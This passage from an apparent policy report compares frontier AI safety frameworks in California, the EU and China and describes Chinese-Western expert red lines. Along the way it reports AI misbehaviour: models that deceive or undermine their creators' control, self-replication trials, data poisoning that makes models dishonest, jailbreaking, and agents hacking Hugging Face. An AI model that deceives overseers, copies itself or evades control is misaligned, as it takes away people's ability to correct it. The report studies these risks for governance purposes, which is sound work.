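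CSIS holds that the same people shaped both sets of rules, which it calls coevolution. For example, Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 before chairing his part of the European work. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report behind SB 53. CSIS also considers President Biden's October 2023 executive order important because it supplied the compute threshold that most state bills still use and that European negotiators took as a benchmark.

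This account fits the evidence, but nearly any sequence of dates would fit it. The chronology is better evidence for a less flattering explanation, that the industry wrote its own rules. Anthropic's policy came out a month before Biden's order and almost two years before the Code. CSIS believes that the Seoul text reflects weeks of negotiation with the companies, and it cites a 2025 Oxford study that found a great deal of alignment between published company frameworks and the Code's safety measures. The failure of the stricter state bills also supports this explanation.

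Companies did not get everything they wanted. They lost the argument over audits in Illinois, and in Europe they won only exceptions to outside evaluation. The state laws also added fines for breaking a framework, which the voluntary versions never had. Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law, published while legislators were debating these bills, is the only framework in the CSIS comparison that leaves out security measures for model weights.

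A combination of the second and third explanations is the most plausible. Companies devised the safety framework, a small circle of experts brought it from one government to another, and legislators made parts of it mandatory. CSIS is right to doubt that the idea spread from the EU, but calling the development "parallel" understates how much developers shaped the result by acting first.

### Whether the duty changes conduct

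The easiest way to look for an effect is to count published frameworks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in March 2025, a month after the deadline set in Seoul. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore failed to publish one. The public promise evidently persuaded many companies to publish, but the others ignored it and faced no legal consequence.

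The best-known developers had already published safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect, so the law mainly makes it harder for them to withdraw those frameworks. A company could have deleted its framework in 2024, but a large developer covered by the law would now face a fine for doing so.

Independent assessments of quality, three of which CSIS cites, have given developers poor marks. The Future of Life Institute concluded in its 2025 index that the industry was "fundamentally unprepared for its own stated goals", and in the next edition, in December 2025, it gave no company better than a C+. A tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers C or worse. SaferAI rated risk management as weak or very weak at every company with a published framework, with a top score of 34%.

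These graders apply their own standards, and a low mark can mean that a company does little or that it discloses little. They still agree well enough to show that a company can have a framework and manage risk badly. Both editions of the index came out before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline for later comparison but can't show the law's effects.

A safety framework may not work even if the developer follows it faithfully. According to CSIS, the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards, and that nobody is sure how well many of them work in practice.

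Better evidence should gradually become available. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on safety incidents, but only in anonymised and combined form. The Illinois audits, which cannot begin before 2028, will be more useful as evidence because they will name the developer and describe where it departed from the rules.

### When a developer loosens its own thresholds

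The obvious objection to all these laws is that developers can change the safety rules they write for themselves. If a model unexpectedly reaches the level that requires costly safeguards, the company could pay for them, delay the release, or take the cheapest option, which is to decide that it had set the level too cautiously.

Developers have loosened their frameworks. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up, but in February 2026 it replaced that promise with more conditional language. These changes show that developers can weaken a framework's most demanding terms under competitive pressure. They don't prove bad faith,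 and both companies gave reasons for them.

One answer is that the law now makes such changes visible. In California, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers the justification, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Employees, journalists and legislators can object to what is published, but the publication requirement does not let the state reject the justification. A developer could also release the model before the 30 days are up.

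Another defence is that legislators would set worse thresholds. John Bailey makes a version of this argument in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A legal threshold based on what models could do in 2023 would probably look outdated now. This is a good reason to keep numbers out of a statute, but it does not settle who should choose the thresholds, because a regulator could set them and revise them every year.

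Europe's rules are the strongest on this point. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and signatories must assess every year whether their measures are adequate and whether they followed them. The AI Office can disagree with their assessments. Signatories also cannot drop any of the four listed risks, so OpenAI, which signed the Code, must still assess harmful manipulation for its European models regardless of what its own framework tracks. The doubts about the AI Office's staffing matter here too, and the Code's chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

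Another weakness of the American approach is that fining companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. A vague framework creates fewer possible violations than a precise one. SB 53 leaves some room for vagueness by requiring a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York's version requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, a small difference in wording that could matter if the state's attorney general brings a case.

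Anthropic held back a dangerous model in April 2026 when it restricted the release of Mythos. CSIS observes that this was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but that no authority could have required it and another company might have decided differently. Since August, the European Commission has been able to restrict such a model in the EU, while the three states still depend on what the developer promises in its own framework.

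## What Chinese developers have promised and delivered

No Chinese law requires a developer to write a safety framework, so the nearest equivalents are voluntary promises. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, and many more have signed similar commitments in China. A state-backed laboratory has also written a framework for developers to copy.

### The Chinese signatories of Seoul

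Zhipu.ai, a Beijing start-up now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among the sixteen companies that the UK government announced as signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese firms beforehand. MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent never signed.

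The promised safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which gave MiniMax and 01.ai three days to produce them. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* stated that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. On the available evidence, that is still true. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues' *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) relied on a list that METR updated in December 2025 and found no published framework from Z.ai, MiniMax or 01.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June, also found none from Z.ai. It does not cover MiniMax or 01.ai, so the evidence on those two is about a year old.

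The other signatories did better, though five of those seventeen had also published nothing, including France's Mistral.

Z.ai lacks a framework, but it was the only Chinese company to answer the index's survey, and the reviewers gave it some credit for how it handles incidents and risks from internal use. They still graded it D–, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and above DeepSeek, Mistral and the American company xAI, which all failed.

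In August 2026, Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model's strong hacking skills were dangerous. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the model's scores on two hacking tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai presented the release as good for defenders and said that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

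The Seoul commitments were meant to produce this kind of caution, but a framework would also have specified in advance which test results would delay the release and which would keep the weights private. Without published thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether anything the partners found could have stopped the release. Z.ai also cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, allowed it to help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 did appear harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safeguards, than other Chinese models with downloadable weights. Resistance to jailbreaking matters less for such models, because people who run the weights themselves can get around the safeguards.

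### The domestic commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by the AI Industry Alliance. The industry ministry guides this consortium, which works closely with CAICT, the ministry's think tank. Together, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), AI Frontiers and Zhang and colleagues name ten of the signatories: the three Seoul companies, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, iFlytek and Tencent. Two other prominent developers, Moonshot and StepFun, are not among those ten.

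Singer argues that there is good reason to think the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, since the two are similar and share some identical language. The differences are easier to see clause by clause.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Assess before release and keep testing throughout the model's life |
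| Thresholds | Define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | None |
| Response to a bad result | Set out the process for a model that reaches a threshold | Take "timely measures" against vulnerabilities and other risks |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | None |
| Publication | A safety framework, by the Paris summit | More transparency, but no framework |
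| Outside scrutiny | Explain what part outsiders play, if any | Enable external oversight |
| Organisation | Accountable governance structures | Resources for a dedicated safety team |
| Data and infrastructure | Less extensive | Stronger security for data, software and hardware |
| Open-source models | No specific clause | Appropriate safety measures |

The Chinese text leaves out the clauses that could block a model's release. A signatory could find in thorough testing that its model helps novices make a pathogen and still release it, as long as it could point to some timely measure it had taken. A Seoul signatory would have to compare the result with a threshold it had already set. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI, after its crackdown on technology companies had hurt the economy.

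In other respects, the Chinese commitments are more extensive than the Seoul commitments. They include a clause on open-source models, which suits an industry that gives away many of its best models, and their security clauses cover more.

CAICT also followed up by asking signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. It encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples, and said it wanted to compile best practices for the industry. Chinese officials therefore knew what a safety framework looked like, but chose to collect information about company practice rather than require each company to publish a framework.

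The companies restated the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. A new clause called for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed in December joined, but DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, did not sign. It has signed only the first of the domestic rounds and has never signed the Seoul commitments. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed further commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

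### China's counterpart to a safety institute

The July restatement took place under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The association launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT.

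The British and American institutes began as new government bodies, whereas CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. This spared the Chinese government from choosing among rivals but left CnAISDA with little capacity of its own. In October 2025, AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. An official from China's economic planning agency had publicly confirmed that the government backed it.

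CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions abroad and leaves any testing to its member institutions. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. A company's safety framework would be an obvious place for these, but neither account of the commitments restated under CnAISDA mentions thresholds.

### The Shanghai framework and its graded lines

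Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab supplied the missing thresholds in July 2025 in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They wrote it as an example for developers to adopt, and it does not bind any company.

The framework and the tests based on it cover seven areas of risk:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI that carries out AI research without adequate control
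- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model misleads people in pursuit of its own aims
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

Each kind of risk has a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for an intolerable level. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. Between the lines, the developer should add safeguards and control who can use the model. Past the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both. In biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which is close to the EU Code's wording on weapons. The framework suggests measuring progress towards that line with question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. These measure relevant knowledge, but they cannot show directly whether a novice could use it in a laboratory.

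The two organisations published test results at the same time, covering Chinese and foreign models. Every model fell in the green or yellow zone, so none crossed a red line. No model reached the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most reached it for persuasion. The testers could not rule out that models had reached it for biology and chemistry.

Later tests used harder tasks, including 17 hacking scenarios. The testers found that newer reasoning models were much better at persuasion, and that contaminating only 1–5% of a model's training data could make it dishonest in unrelated areas. They had also begun to study agents that expand their own memory and tools.

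AI Frontiers describes the 2025 tests as a significant step because China had previously done little work on deception or CBRN misuse. The risks and methods resembled those in British and American testing, and the lab used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. This is convergence in how researchers test models, but it does not yet extend to how developers decide on releases, because a laboratory that tests other companies' models cannot impose the response its red line requires.

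### What the risk monitoring shows

One-off tests do not show whether models are becoming safer, so Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that repeatedly tests models from several countries. It gives each model a risk index in each of four domains. An early report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that the highest index recorded so far had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These figures track the riskiest model, so they could rise even if most models became safer.

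OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low scores throughout. Scores for the DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba Qwen models rose at first and then fell in some areas, including cyber offence. This is consistent with Chinese developers adding safeguards as their models improved, but the scores alone don't establish the cause.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform may explain some of the increase. Even so, developers that promised in 2024 to keep testing their models now need to test them for much more dangerous abilities.

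### How much developers disclose

Few Chinese developers publish their safety test results. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of the models, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). At least seven of the nine companies had signed the December 2024 commitments.

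The percentage makes the record look somewhat worse than it is. The count averages about 95 models per company and starts three years before the commitments, so it probably includes many small or specialised models that nobody would expect a developer to test for catastrophic risks. Counting developers instead of models is a better measure of how common the practice is, but the share is still low. A Concordia AI survey, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that three of thirteen developers had published results of risk evaluations.

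Neither figure measures how much testing companies do in private. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without releasing the results. A company can fulfill its promise to test while doing little to keep its promise of transparency, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing it from one that had not tested.

### Adoption, reputation or compliance

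Chinese developers could be adopting frontier safety practices, imitating them to look responsible abroad, or doing what domestic regulators expect. Compliance explains most of their record, although real adoption has become more visible since summer 2026.

Chinese regulators mostly do not ask developers for a safety framework. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks for providers to test before offering a generative AI service to the public, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) describes a new state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. A company that tests mainly to satisfy its regulator would concentrate on these problems and report the results privately, which is close to what Chinese developers do. The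 Future of Life Institute similarly concludes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership.

Official testing has started to include extreme dangers. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes how companies can register to have their models assessed and receive certificates. The certificates give them a commercial reason to take part. But CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models, and Concordia AI notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. If CAICT tested for all these dangers and named the models, developers could achieve much of what the Seoul commitments were meant to achieve by meeting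 domestic expectations.

Concern for reputation abroad may explain some of the signatures. MiniMax and 01.ai signed just before an international summit, and CnAISDA launched at the same one. But publishing a safety framework is an easy way to impress foreigners, and none of the three Seoul signatories did it. The December commitments were also poorly suited to impressing foreigners, since a domestic industry body issued them in Chinese. Singer more convincingly attributes their resemblance to the Seoul commitments to Beijing's habit of launching a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international effort. Beijing announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration.

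The best evidence of real adoption is work that no published Chinese rule requires. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is one example, and DeepSeek's private testing is another if the reports are right. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi models. Much of this concerns hacking, where the danger is immediate and a company's own customers could be victims. There is less sign of similar action on biological weapons or loss of control.

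Chinese research on frontier safety is also growing. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But the research groups are concentrated in universities, so the rise is weak evidence of what developers do.

Chinese developers answer the charge of neglect by arguing that American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, which leaves them less computing power for safety testing. Graylin and colleagues relay this argument from the 2026 World AI Conference. It has some force for tests that need a lot of computing power, such as those in which agents spend many hours trying to break into a simulated network. It does not explain the missing frameworks, because writing down thresholds takes almost no computing power, and neither does publishing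 the results of tests a company has already run. A developer short of chips could also state in its framework which tests it had to omit.

### Frameworks as emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, propose making safety frameworks compulsory through China's existing institutions. The Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, rescue and containment, and rebuilding. China has used this system for natural disasters, serious accidents and public health emergencies. In February 2025, it added AI safety to the risks that its National Emergency Response Plan lists for monitoring.

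A safety framework would serve the first two phases. The developer would prepare by deciding which safeguards to add at each threshold, then monitor the danger by testing its models at set intervals. The proposal compares this to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which reduce the harm once a fire has started. The frameworks would fill a gap, because existing guidelines for AI emergencies barely mention frontier risks.

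Regulators would enforce the requirement through registration. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a provider already has to keep documents on its training data, data labelling and monitoring plans, and its model must pass an assessment of the 31 listed risks. Zhang and colleagues would add to the documents a safety framework with several thresholds above the model's current abilities and the safeguards planned for each. They would also add tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment, for which regulators could use Shanghai AI Lab's suite. Regulators could let developers set their own thresholds, as California does, or require particular safeguards at particular levels.

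This proposal would give China a binding duty comparable to those in Europe and the American states, and stricter in one respect. California lets a developer release a model after publishing its framework and assessment, whereas a Chinese regulator could refuse to register a model that failed. The proposal would not cover models that a company uses only internally, because they are never registered. It also acknowledges that officials may impose rigid requirements, that companies may underreport what they find, and that tests can miss dangers nobody has anticipated.

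There is some precedent for such a change. According to Singer, the AI Industry Alliance's recommendations and voluntary pledge from 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Under a February 2024 draft of the security requirements for generative AI, providers were to pay attention to long-term risks, including self-replication, malware and help with biological or chemical weapons. The 31 risks in the 2025 standard do not include these dangers, so regulators have considered them once without making companies test for them.

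Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have outlined a national AI law that would require developers to assess and monitor their models' extreme risks and take technical measures to prevent a catastrophe, according to Concordia AI. The outline does not commit the government, which has not yet published its own bill.

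## Red lines agreed by Chinese and Western experts

Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have repeatedly agreed on limits stricter than any in Chinese, European or American law. They call these red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that nobody should permit in an AI system, whatever the benefit. Most of the agreements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings. Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first in October 2023. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no funding from AI companies.

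### The Beijing list

At the first meeting, near Oxford, the participants recommended that governments define red lines. They wrote their own list at the second, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries:

- Autonomous replication or improvement. No system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
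- Power seeking. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapons. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

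Enforcing the other red lines depends on the one against deception, because tests for them are unreliable if a model can hide its abilities from testers.

The signatories asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. They also wanted countries to trade in AI only with partners whose rules met a global standard, as determined by an international audit. Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines.

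Twenty-four people signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. The Chinese signatories included Yao, Zhang, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, ByteDance's head of research, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai). The Western signatories included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. No employee of a leading American developer signed. The next day, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. No government adopted the list. Ten weeks later, Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, which let companies set their own thresholds.

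### Venice, Shanghai and London

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that show a model may be close to a red line. Past such a threshold, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the system is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. An international body would bring national safety authorities together and, in time, help to verify compliance. The signatories included Zhipu's chief scientist and Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

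The idea of early-warning thresholds may have come to the Venice dialogue from Shanghai. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, proposed yellow warning lines and red lines in July 2024. Two of the lab's researchers then signed in Venice. The dialogue may therefore not be the reason that China's state-backed AI safety association called for early-warning thresholds five months later.

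By the Shanghai dialogue of July 2025, the participants regarded deception as a present problem, saying that some existing systems were both able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. The Chinese signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* include a co-founder of the developer StepFun and two officials of the government think tank CAICT. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Bowman also signed. Around the same time, Hinton met Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, who sits on the Politburo, and a vice minister of science. Concordia AI notes that the official accounts of those meetings do not specify which risks Hinton and the officials discussed.

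The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, focused on misuse. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell again led the signatories, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They warned that terrorists, criminals and lone individuals with little capacity of their own would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. In the full text, reproduced in Tsinghua University's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they state that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. They ask governments and developers to set thresholds of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

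These London thresholds are less strict than the Beijing list, because a model that reaches one can still go on sale once defenders have had time to prepare. They are also closer to what companies do. Z.ai followed much the same procedure when it delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August, though no legal agreement required it.

In September 2026, two participants in a separate dialogue, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua, proposed military red lines, including a ban on autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed them, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

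### The Global Call

The broadest appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, came in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

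The campaign's page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, lists supporters in companies and legislatures. OpenAI's chief scientist signed, as did Anthropic's chief information security officer and a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. Yao, Zhang and the Tsinghua dean Xue Lan signed from China, and Z.ai joined as an organisation, which no leading American developer did. The legislators who signed include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament.

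The organisers won this support partly by not endorsing any particular red line. They offer only examples, ranging from self-replication to mass surveillance, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Signatories therefore support having red lines, but not necessarily the five in the Beijing statement.

The organisers of the follow-up workshops report that the same six areas of risk came up at every one. But The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which covers a workshop with 76 experts, lists seven areas and states that its specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants".

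The diplomatic plan has mostly failed so far. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026, then agree on a fuller list at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. The Geneva meeting took place, but Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief was still calling for common limits and independent verification in September. By early December, governments had not announced the kind of agreement demanded in the Call.

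### Five steps from red line to rule

To become a rule, a red line needs a testable definition, a test, a warning threshold before the line, someone with the authority to check, and a consequence for crossing it. Autonomous replication is a good example because it appears on nearly every list of red lines and sounds simple.

The Beijing and Shanghai statements define the red line on self-replication differently. The Beijing statement forbids a system that is *able* to copy itself without human approval and assistance, while the Shanghai statement concerns actions that an AI must never take. A model that could copy itself but has never done so would break the Beijing rule and comply with the Shanghai one. Ability also depends on access, since an agent that can reach its own weights and a spare server may need little more capability than a file-copying program. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University,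 one of the two Brookings–Tsinghua authors, raised a similar problem about "meaningful human control". He argued that without a shared definition, both countries could use the phrase to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

Engineers can test for replication by putting an agent in a sealed network with an empty machine, giving it a goal and counting the runs that end with a working copy. A harder version would require the agent to steal its weights, pay for its own server and keep the copy running after someone shut down the original. In 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan ran an easier version, in which the agent already had access to its weights. They reported in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* that a Meta model succeeded in 50% of trials and an Alibaba model in 90%.

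Seven months later, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI tested 18 models for several dangers, including self-replication, and found that none had crossed a red line. The most likely explanation is that the two teams set the line in different places. Pan signed the Shanghai statement that month, so even experts who agree on a red line may disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

A warning threshold must leave enough time to act. Suppose regulators set the red line at 40% success on the harder test, and the success rate doubles every four months. If a developer tests every four months and needs two more to add safeguards, six months can pass between a result just below the warning threshold and the safeguards being in place. The success rate could grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in that time, so the warning threshold would have to be about 14%. A threshold of 30% would be too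 late. The Venice statement endorsed the principle, and the Shanghai framework has graded lines for self-replication, but no two governments have agreed on a number.

Governments are much further apart on who may check compliance with red lines. The Venice signatories wanted independent auditors to have access to a developer's staff, systems and records. Writing from a Tsinghua research centre, Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that outsiders could check a system without seeing its weights, though where to place a red line would remain a political decision. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to a model. Nobody has that right across borders, and the United States opposes creating it. Its delegate Michael Kratsios told the UN in September 2025 that Washington would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over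 AI, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports.

The signatories of the 2023 Oxford statement proposed the most drastic consequence for crossing a red line, the immediate termination of the system, "including all copies", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. This penalty could fail against a system that had replicated itself, because copies on unknown servers would be hard to find. It would also be useless against a model whose weights anyone could download. A workable rule would have to take effect at the warning threshold, probably by stopping the release of the weights. This would affect Chinese developers most, because they release the weights of many of their best models, and no expert statement specifies who would order them to stop or compensate them.

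### What the law already covers

No law in the three systems bans the abilities on the Beijing list. The table compares each entry with the nearest rule or advice for developers.

| Beijing red line | EU, for signatories of the Code | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or self-improvement | Assess as part of loss of control | Assess if the model could evade control and cause mass harm | Advice only |
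| Power seeking | Assess as part of loss of control | Not named separately | Advice only |
| Weapons | Assess, and reduce unacceptable risk | Assess "expert-level assistance" | Advice only |
| Cyberattacks | Assess, including help to human attackers | Assess attacks without meaningful human oversight | Advice only |
| Deception | Assess as part of loss of control | Report some real cases to the state | Advice only |

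The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, such as social scoring, but none of them is on the Beijing list. The Commission can restrict or recall a model that poses one of the listed dangers after weighing its risks. This is a strong power, but a red line is supposed to apply without such weighing.

California's nearest equivalent is a reporting duty in SB 53. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The duty applies even if no one has been hurt, but it doesn't require developers to stop running the model.

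### From scientists to states

The organisers of the Global Call expect governments to follow the experts because red lines are the "lowest common denominator", meaning that even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. The scientists' agreement partly supports this. It shows that Chinese and Western specialists agree on enough of the dangers that their differences need not prevent a treaty, and officials listen to some of the signatories.

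But the signatories do not speak for their governments. The Chinese signatories are closer to government and include a former vice minister and officials of a ministry's think tank, while the American ones are mostly academics and researchers at non-profits. The organisers count Vice President Vance among the politicians who support binding international guardrails. That is hard to reconcile with the American position at the UN, where Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that China's ambassador called at the same meeting for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. The experts' statements are therefore a better guide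 to official Chinese language than to American policy. Even in China, the Carnegie Endowment found, leaders' immediate priority was to promote innovation for economic growth.

Many of the people who would have to obey the red lines were also missing. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba or DeepSeek is listed as a signatory of the Beijing, Venice or Shanghai statements. Industry participation has improved, and senior staff at three American developers signed the Global Call. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also lists staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic alongside one of the CAICT officials. But most of them signed as individuals, and Z.ai's missing safety framework suggests that a company's signature may not mean much more.

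A red line is also easiest to accept while no model is close to crossing it. When OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks only if the damage amounted to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and nobody had the authority to decide whether it did. The line on self-improvement is becoming contested too, since developers now want AI to do AI research. But incidents can also push governments to act. The Hugging Face intrusion was part of the background to the Security Council's September meeting, its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

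Those who still expect states to agree point out that states have done so before without trusting each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The Global Call's organisers cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The biological convention is a weak precedent, because it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after joining it. The chemical convention has a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles.

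Scientists' meetings in the Cold War are the closest precedent for the dialogues. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought American, Soviet and other scientists together unofficially to discuss nuclear weapons. In 1958, experts sent by their governments met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a system for detecting nuclear tests. The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes.

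This precedent suggests that the easiest red lines to put in a treaty would be those each government can check for itself. Any government can test a released model for hacking skill or knowledge of weapons. A model copying itself inside its developer's data centre is more like an underground test, because a foreign government would be unlikely to detect it without inspectors.

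## How a developer chooses between complying, withdrawing and moving

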